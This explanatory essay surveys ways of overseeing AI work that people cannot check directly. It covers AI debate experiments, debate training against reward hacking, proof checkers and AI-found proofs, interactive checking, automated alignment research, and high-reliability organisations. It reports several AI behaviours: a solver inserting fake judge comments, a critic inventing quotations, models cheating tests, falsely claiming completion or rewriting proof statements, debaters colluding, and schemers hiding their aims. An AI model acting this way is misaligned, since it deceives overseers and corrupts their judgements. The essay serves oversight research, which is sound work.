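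The difference is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test appears to count each group's answer once for every member, treating the answers of at most 40 groups as 120 independent answers. In a second study, groups were again slightly worse on these arguments, but the difference was not significant. Neither study found a significant change in the overall measure of belief bias, so the suggestion that discussion slightly reduces it has little support.

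### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using argument when an AI's work is too complicated for a person to judge directly. Suppose a company wants to know whether a payroll program calculates overtime correctly, but the program is too long for a human judge to read. One AI system answers that the calculation is correct, and another answers that it isn't. Both systems can read the whole program, but the judge sees only the question and what the two systems write.

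The debaters take turns making short statements. The second debater writes that the program ignores overtime on shifts that cross midnight. The first replies that line 412 handles those shifts. The second answers that line 412 works only on weekdays. The judge can now read that line or test a single Saturday night shift, and then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In training, developers repeat the game on many questions and adjust the AI so that it wins more often. The two debaters are usually copies of the same model, which makes them equally capable. The method depends on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and an AI trained to win should become more honest.

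Debate could save the judge a great deal of work. Suppose an answer depends on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten, which makes 1,000 claims at the lowest level. If the answer is wrong, an honest debater can point to a false claim among the first ten and then to a false claim beneath it at each level, so the judge has to check only one of the 1,000. Irving and colleagues compare this to a result in the mathematics of computation. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle only problems whose correct answers have a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could handle a class of problems that is thought to be much larger, including working out who wins from a given position in many board games.

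An honest debater may be unable to find the false claim in an opponent's argument. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes earlier trials at OpenAI in which dishonest human debaters could win by using ambiguous language or "obfuscated arguments", whose flaws are hard to find. For example, an honest opponent may be sure that a 200-step argument reaches a false conclusion but be unable to say which step is wrong.

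Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. In OpenAI's example, the digit was a 5. The dishonest debater revealed pixels along its lower curve to make it look like a 6, and the honest one revealed pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. This was an easy test of honesty, though, because the debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not invent any.

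### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Later researchers mostly used questions about a short story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and debaters could show the judge certified quotations from them. Researchers usually compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser's answer is wrong half the time.

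*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters and found that debate worked better than consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used AI debaters and found that human judges did better than AI judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters to win also made the judge more accurate.

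Much of the benefit may have come from the quotations, which gave the judge evidence he or she otherwise lacked. In a 2024 study by Google DeepMind researchers, judges who could see the same material as the debaters did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question on their own. An overseer who has all the documents but can't follow them is in the same position as those judges.

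### A large test with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported 507 human judgements from five experiments. Participants recruited online chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical subject that they were unlikely to know well. In one pair, the true statement was that a European fusion experiment had produced a record 59 megajoules of energy, and the false one was that it had failed to sustain any fusion reactions. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

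These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Arrangement | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | |
| Single judge, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | |
| Majority vote of three, debate | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Weighted vote of three, debate | 45.8 | 65.3 | |
| Debate, then discussion | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |

The main debate result comes from 92 people, of whom 19 switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But overall accuracy was a modest 57.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the margin of error runs from about 47 to 68 per cent.

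Carro and colleagues balanced participants' general beliefs so that about half began with a correct view of the subject, such as that scientists have achieved controlled fusion. But accuracy on the specific questions still started below chance in this experiment, and part of the 16-point gain may reflect that low start. Across all 324 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, including those who went on to a discussion, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 per cent. This is probably a better guide to the effect. Among the 45 people in the main experiment who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, so most still chose the wrong answer.

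Consultancy, in which people hear from one adviser, made them more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate. People usually consult chatbots this way, so they may become overconfident too. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debate. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85, about 28 per cent of the total, 75 per cent of them were right. An organisation could act on such judgements and send the rest to someone else.

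For the voting results, Carro and colleagues simulated 72 three-person juries by grouping people who had read the same debate separately and counting their votes afterwards. Weighted voting gave more influence to people who said they were more confident. Because the votes reuse judgements from the other experiments, they are not separate evidence that debate works. They do suggest that an organisation could improve on a single judge simply by asking three people separately and combining their votes.

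Unlike discussion of the card problem, talking for three to ten minutes after the debate added nothing, probably because nobody could demonstrate the answer. Someone who sees why the 7 matters can prove it to the group, but someone who believed the fusion experiment had succeeded could only repeat what everyone had just read.

AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72 to 48 per cent. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, a judge in the minority changed its answer 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for judges in the majority. Across panels of copies that did not need a consensus, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent.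 The judges in these panels were also assigned different personalities, which may explain part of the improvement.

The questions were easier to settle than many that overseers face, since anyone with internet access could have looked up most of the answers. The debaters also argued for positions the researchers had assigned, and nobody had trained them to beat these judges.

### Steering towards a judge's blind spots

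Trained debaters could be much more dangerous. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's systematic errors. Suppose a judge would correctly assess 95 per cent of all possible arguments about a machine. If arguments came up at random, she would be wrong 5 per cent of the time. But a debater trained on thousands of her verdicts could learn what the arguments she misjudges have in common and use one in every debate. If she neglects base rates, for example, it could win by stressing that an alarm detects every fault without mentioning how rare faults are. Its opponent could explain the base rate, but that helps only if the judge understands the explanation.

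A judge's average accuracy is therefore not a good measure of how safe it is to rely on her. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average cases, not the worst that a debater could do.

Voudouris proposes using juries of human judges. If the jurors have different weaknesses, an argument that exploits one juror's weakness will not mislead most of the others. But when most people share a weakness, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single juror.

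Letting the jurors talk might help with a mistake like the one about the alarm, because someone who knows the calculation can work through it for the others. It would not help with a shared mistake that no juror can recognise. An organisation could look for such mistakes by having jurors judge debates in which it already knows the answer and has told one debater to use any means to win with a false claim.

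### Training AI systems by debate

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge answer a question. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind have now tested this with a capable model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one AI system, the judge, rewards another's answers. The system in training often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

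Kenton and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. In the version without debate, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, so six acceptances gave a reward of 0.75. Rewards rose throughout training, but the share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did this in almost every solution.

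In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received whatever part of the reward the solver did not. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers based the reward on the true answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but accuracy then stayed near the peak instead of falling. This helps developers who lack the true answers, because they cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

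The critic used tactics that an honest debater would avoid. It wrote in bold type and capital letters, and it invented quotations from the solution when facing a weaker version of the judge. It also won nearly every time by writing very long critiques, until Kenton and colleagues limited each one to 150 words. The limit stopped the critic from winning this way, but it could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

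Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, are not very worried about a critic that lies. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic's attacks only need to improve that answer. This is a reasonable defence of the training method, but it doesn't support reading a debate to learn which side is right.

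Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues casts doubt on the assumption that truth has the advantage. They used the true answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its only task, so its great difficulty was getting the judge to accept the truth.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps on programming and logic problems, without any training. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without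 testing them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test before relying on a critic.

So far, the evidence that debate improves training comes mainly from mathematics, where researchers can check the result. Developers most need help with fuzzy tasks, such as open-ended research, which have no clear criterion of success and which humans judge unreliably. On these tasks, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate works only if both systems are trying to win. Two systems that already shared an aim of their own could agree to mislead the judge, with neither pointing out the other's most important error.

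## Formulas, checklists and proof checkers

The judge of a debate still has to decide who is right, and a skilled debater may exploit the judge's blind spots. For some tasks, people can reduce this risk by writing down in advance how they will decide, as a formula, a list of steps or a set of rules for a computer. The procedure then does part of the work that people do badly.

### Predicting with a formula

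In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole. An expert could weigh the facts mentally, or a clerk could enter them into a formula based on past cases. Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the expert or more so.

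*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a formula, and found the formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. By one count, the formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 65. More experienced experts did no better against the formula, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person they were assessing.

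So experts did at least as well as the formula in about half the studies. In most of the eight where they did better, they had information that the formula lacked. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule the formula, because he will probably stay at home. Experts lose this advantage if they overrule the formula too often because of ordinary details, as the less successful judges did with out-of-state addresses.

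Even a crude formula can do well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students at the University of Oregon with the ratings their teachers gave them some years later. The correlation was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that imitated how the committee weighed the facts reached 0.25, probably because it applied the same weights to every student. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's previous college reached 0.48. Weights fitted to past students reached only 0.38 on new ones, because weights based on few students partly reflect chance.

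The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee because it covers only students the committee admitted, and those it would have rated lowest never received later ratings. Even with equal weights, the formula still needed someone who knew that grades and test scores mattered and which outcome to predict. Like expert intuition, formulas also need reliable cues and known outcomes, so nobody can fit one to the failures of a system that has not yet failed.

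### Two studies of the same checklist

A checklist leaves the judgement to people but stops them from forgetting a step. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and that no sponge remains inside.

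*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Alex Haynes and colleagues, 2009) covers 7,688 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, some treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist and some after. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) covers more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals, also from before and after they introduced checklists.

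| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Haynes and colleagues** | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| **Urbach and colleagues** | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. One likely reason for the difference is how the hospitals adopted the checklist. In the eight-hospital study, local teams trained the staff and observers recorded what happened in the theatre. The share of patients who received all six basic safety steps the observers tracked rose from 34 to 57 per cent. Ontario required hospitals to report how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it almost always. But a nurse can tick every box while nobody else is listening, and the hospital can still report that the checklist was used.

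Adoption may not fully explain the different results. Ontario's patients started at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. Its results are also compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death. The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, and staff may have taken more care because observers were present. Still, an organisation that introduces a checklist for approving AI actions would learn more by watching whether reviewers carry out the steps than by counting completed forms.

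### When checking is easier than finding

Someone who wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 can try dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, but the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication, without knowing how the other person found it or trusting them.

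Some claims about factors are harder to check. The number 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself, so there is no pair of numbers to show. The simplest way to check is to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89. One example can be enough to prove that something exists, but proving that nothing of a certain kind exists requires ruling out every possibility.

A famous mathematical problem fell to an example of the first kind in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture was about rules, built from sums and products, that turn a set of numbers into another set of the same size. It held that if such a rule can be reversed in the neighbourhood of every point, it can be reversed everywhere. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample and credited Anthropic's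 AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The rule turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

If x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, the results are −1/4, 0 and 0. If x is 1, y is −3/2 and z is 13/2, the first result is −13/16 + 9/16, which is also −1/4, and the other two are again 0. Two different inputs give the same output, so nobody can tell from the output which input produced it. The other half of the check, that the rule can be reversed locally, takes more algebra. It means showing that one expression, the Jacobian determinant, always equals −2.

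The mathematician Terence Tao calls this an "extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). But he thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the rule, because about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel out for the determinant to be constant.

### How a proof checker works

Most proofs are too long to check this way, and human readers miss mistakes. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formally written proof follows from fixed rules. The best known is Lean, which dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking of their own work.

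Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first write the statement in Lean's language, including a definition of "even" as twice some whole number. Then they write the proof. If the numbers are 2k and 2m, their sum is 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is twice a whole number. A small part of the Lean program, called the kernel, checks each step against the definitions, the basic rules of logic and theorems it has already accepted. If the proof had 2km instead of 2(k + m), the kernel would reject it.

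The proof can come from any source, including a professor, a student's guess or an AI system that nobody understands, because only the kernel's check determines whether it passes. This greatly reduces how much people have to trust. Tao told Live Science that making AI systems write in such a language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs.

But the kernel itself can have a bug. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of a well-known conjecture about whole numbers, which Lean accepted although it was invalid. The developers, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, attribute this to a kernel bug that they fixed an hour after it was reported to them. A second checker, written separately, did not have that bug, but Lean's release notes (2026) warn that a proof could exploit different bugs in both at once.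 Two checkers are safer than one, but less so against someone looking for flaws in both.

### Proofs that people have checked but not understood

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard some computing problems are. In these problems, a solution should satisfy many constraints at once. Roughly, even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find, as Quanta Magazine explains in *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). The proof has a Lean version.

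The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving this conjecture for as long as he had known her. She told him that the paper was "impossible to read" without AI help, cited irrelevant work, and used a new construction that she called "some alien craziness". To find out what one part of the proof established, she asked OpenAI's model Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. She also thought that there was a lot to learn from the proof and that a more natural one might exist.

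In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without the equivalent of creases. As with the Jacobian conjecture, one counterexample was enough. But verifying this one requires showing that none of infinitely many possible matches is smooth, and no short calculation does that. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) counts 327,902 lines in the Lean files.

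OpenAI gave two arguments for the result, and only one has a Lean version. The other builds on mathematics that Kim Morrison helped to develop, but Morrison still wanted it checked in Lean. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted, but added that without a Lean proof of the second argument, "maybe it is nonsense!", and invited other people and their AIs to help write one.

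Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details nine years ago. When a new counterexample appeared in 2026, he first asked whether anyone had formalised it in Lean.

Others want understanding as well as certainty. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) asked readers whether a Lean-verified proof they could not understand would satisfy them. In *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), Avigad argues that mathematics aims for understanding as well as true statements. Mathematicians have been trying to develop that understanding after a result is established. Tao, for example, has reworked the Jacobian counterexample so that most of it no longer looks like a miracle, though he still lacks a fully satisfying geometric explanation for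 one step.

Another of the October results, about the distribution of prime numbers, was simplified several times within weeks. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version through conversations with Astra, and that a Cambridge undergraduate produced a three-page one. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, generally avoids reading AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

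Whether someone needs to understand a proof depends on what they want to do with the result. A checked proof is enough for an engineer who only needs to know that a method always gives the right answer. If the problem changes slightly, she needs either to know which parts of the proof still apply or to get a new proof that the checker accepts.

### What people still have to judge

A proof checker verifies that a proof supports the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Derek Jones, 2026) describes AI systems that rewrote a problem to make it easier, proved the new version, and did not show that it was equivalent to the original.

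A company might ask for a proof that its program sorts a list of customers correctly, and state the requirement as "the output is in alphabetical order". A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list meets this requirement. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same names as the input. This gap is obvious once someone points it out, but a long specification can have many like it.

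Keeping the statement separate from the proof makes the comparison easier. The Lean manual recommends this for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". A person writes the statement in a trusted environment, and a separate tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. For the four-dimensional disproof, OpenAI adapted its statement from Lean's shared mathematical library. A specialist can compare a few lines and their definitions with the conjecture without reading the other 300,000 lines. The comparison also shows which claims the check covers. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the formal theorem covers the existence of one counterexample, while the accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many.

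Mathematicians agree on what a sphere is, but safe behaviour for a machine in the world is much harder to define. Engineers at the waterworks described earlier might prove that the dosing software always keeps the chlorine reading within legal limits. Even if the proof were perfect, the software would still overdose the water when the sensor read too low. To prove anything about safety, the engineers would have to refer to the chlorine in the water itself and state what they assume about the sensor. For an AI system that answers questions or manages other people's work, nobody has a definition of "harmful" precise enough to give to a proof checker.

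### Checking a claim by asking questions

Some claims are too long for a person to check in full but have parts they can test. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a procedure for these cases. An AI makes a claim, and a person repeatedly asks for details and checks them. The person accepts the claim after enough checks have passed, and rejects it if one fails or time runs out. Questions that only ask for clarification do not count as evidence.

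The procedure depends on knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim, whatever the AI answers. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 requirements for speakers and rooms, but the schedule breaks one. An organiser who checks a requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict. If she keeps picking at random, with repeats allowed, she needs 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent, whereas checking each of the 20 requirements once would be certain to find it.

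Random checks are far more useful when each one is likely to reveal any error. Multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) takes a lot of arithmetic, but checking a claimed product takes much less. A person can add up a random selection of the product's columns, add up the same columns of the second matrix, and multiply the first matrix by that second sum. The result should equal the first sum. If the claimed product is wrong, at least half of all possible selections will reveal the error, so a wrong product passes five such checks at most once in 32 times.

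A single mistake in checking can lead people to reject a true claim. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, a true claim might pass five checks only 90 per cent of the time and 59 checks only 30 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues show that splitting a review into small checks helps when each check becomes easy enough to make up for the larger number of checks.

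Their guarantees therefore require a claim that is definitely true or false and does not change during the review. They also require known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. Nobody has measured the limits for human mistakes. In the paper's simulations, a second AI took the person's place. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

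### Tasks with no such check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the AI Security Institute, deals with work that does not meet these conditions. The paper is about a plan to have AI systems do alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Each generation of AI would help establish that the next was safe, and people would gradually hand over more of the work.

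Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, because people can check whether it works, while deciding what the experiment implies about a future AI system is a fuzzy one. Some tasks with no written criterion are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the ones where human judgement is systematically wrong, and they think alignment research depends on two of these in particular.

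Developers of powerful AI have to work out what their tests measure. They cannot safely put a system in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well the results apply to the system they care about.

The other is combining evidence. In the paper's example, an AI system produces ten studies, each suggesting that its successor is not scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. If the developers start with even odds, and each result is twice as likely when the successor is not scheming as when it is, ten independent results would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten studies rely on the same doubtful assumption, together they may be little stronger as evidence than one, which would leave the probability at about 33 per cent.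 The overall conclusion could therefore be badly wrong even if every study is correct on its own terms.

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiment and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in AI research will be harder to spot. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Some will be unlike human errors. For example, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test", so the system being tested could see the test's purpose. AI-produced studies will also be more numerous and more alike, because they come from copies of the same model, and some may rest on arguments no human can follow.

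Scientists usually recover from mistakes by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues argue that here, the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. Developers can reduce this risk by giving a new system little power at first, but a system that was hiding its aims might behave well until it had more power.

The evidence for the argument is uneven. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. These results show that AI systems produce misleading work when a task is too hard. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can catch many such errors fairly easily for now, and nobody has compared how often reviewers miss errors in AI research and in human research. The point about combining evidence is stronger, because it follows from the arithmetic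 of correlated errors and applies to human research too.

Breaking a fuzzy task into smaller ones may not remove the difficulty. Someone still has to judge how relevant each experiment is and combine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. AI debate does not yet have a good method for combining answers. In earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues describe, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

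Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods of oversight on problems with known answers. Non-experts could supervise work that experts can mark, or one team could use AI to hide errors in a set of papers while another team looked for them. These tests would show which methods help people judge work beyond their own ability. They cannot include arguments that no expert can follow, because nobody could mark the answers.

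## How organisations oversee hazardous technology

Testing reviewers on problems with known answers requires someone to keep the answers secret, record the results and act on them. That work has to continue when overseers leave, so it usually falls to an organisation. An organisation can divide a job so that one person checks another's work, and have a safety inspector report to someone other than the manager she inspects. It can also keep records of past failures, rehearse emergencies and give people the power to stop work.

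US Navy aircraft carriers rely on most of these. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) concluded that probably nobody in the Navy knew every task involved in flying aircraft safely from a carrier. Almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months. Written procedures warned newcomers about actions that had gone wrong before, and long-serving petty officers taught them much of the rest. Before each deployment the crew practised for weeks, first with single aircraft and then with more at once. When one carrier cut this practice by two weeks to save money, the risks to its crew and equipment visibly rose.

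Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to stop flights if he saw certain dangers. He did not have to ask a superior first, and nobody would punish him for a mistaken stop.

### A crew that computes its ship's position

Faulkner's example of a ship's navigation team comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who sailed with such teams. Hutchins (1995) argues in *Cognition in the Wild* that a group can have cognitive abilities that nobody could predict from knowing its members.

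Near land, a team of up to ten fixes a ship's position about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe the steps in *Review Symposium*. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks and read the compass bearing of each. A recorder writes the bearings down and repeats them aloud. The plotter then draws a line on the chart through each landmark along its bearing, and the ship is where the lines cross. The plotter can do this without looking outside, and the sailors who sight the landmarks do not work out the position themselves.

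Two bearing lines would be enough to fix a position. The third is a check, because three lines form a small triangle that grows if one bearing is wrong. At a distance of two kilometres, an error of one degree in a bearing moves its line by about 35 metres.

Seifert and Hutchins found in *Learning from Error* that ship navigation teams made many mistakes but caught nearly all of them. Sailors start with the simple job of reading bearings and move up to recording and plotting them, so the person who receives a bearing has usually done the job of the person who read it. They also work within earshot of one another. Some ships add an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the others and does none of the calculations.

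On one ship the gyrocompass, which gives bearings from true north, failed as the ship entered harbour. For each landmark, the team now had to add four numbers:

true bearing = magnetic compass heading + deviation + variation + bearing relative to the bow

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a ship's navigation team that settled, after some chaos, into a stable way of dividing its arithmetic. The team had to correct for deviation, which is caused by the ship's own metal, and for variation, the difference between magnetic and true north. Three landmarks take nine additions if someone works out each sum separately, but only five if someone first adds the three numbers common to all the sums and reuses the result. Hutchins argues that nobody planned this division of labour. People adjusted to the demands they saw, and the team had found the solution before any member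 could have described it.

### Whether serious accidents are avoidable

Some systems leave no time for that kind of adjustment. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Collins's *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* illustrates both with passages from the book. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that processes move fast and nobody can easily stop them or isolate the failed parts. On one airliner, a worn wire happened to run behind a coffee maker, and extra current burned a whole bundle of wires. The pilots had to land without flaps or working warning lights.

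Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, attributes the accident to four failures that the operators could easily have handled one at a time. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge, because tight coupling calls for quick central decisions, but often only the people closest to a complex process can work out what is happening.

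Rochlin and his colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that did hazardous work with few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity grid. They called these high-reliability organisations. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, although these totals are not adjusted for how much it flew. The Berkeley researchers attributed these organisations' safety records to constant training, attention to small problems, and letting people with the relevant knowledge make urgent decisions.

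Neither side's evidence settles the matter. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that Perrow's classification puts aircraft among the most accident-prone systems and mining among the less accident-prone, although aviation has the better safety record. Perrow acknowledged that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly by how often they had accidents. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations because they were safe, so they could not tell whether less safe ones had the same habits. They also watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that they studied units such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole ship.

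The two positions are partly compatible. If each of 400 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, each plant is very safe, but the industry would average about one disaster every 25 years. Leveson and colleagues also argue that engineers can often choose how tightly coupled a system is. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes.

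Whether a worker can safely stop an operation depends on what is happening around it. When a sailor calls off a landing on an aircraft carrier, the aircraft flies on into mostly empty sky. A pilot who calls off a landing at a busy airport may cross the path of another aircraft taking off, so someone has to plan the runways and routes to make this safe.

Leveson and colleagues add that reliable parts do not guarantee safety. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded, they produced a brief signal, as was normal. The software treated this signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. If each team had inspected only its own part, it would have found nothing wrong.

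### How flying became safer

*Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) suggests that the two theories could be reconciled in organisations that learn from small failures before a large one. Commercial aviation is the strongest example. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a hill after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the hill. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

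In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, generally does not penalise someone for an unintentional violation that they report within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has no power to punish pilots, which gives them less reason to hide a mistake from it.

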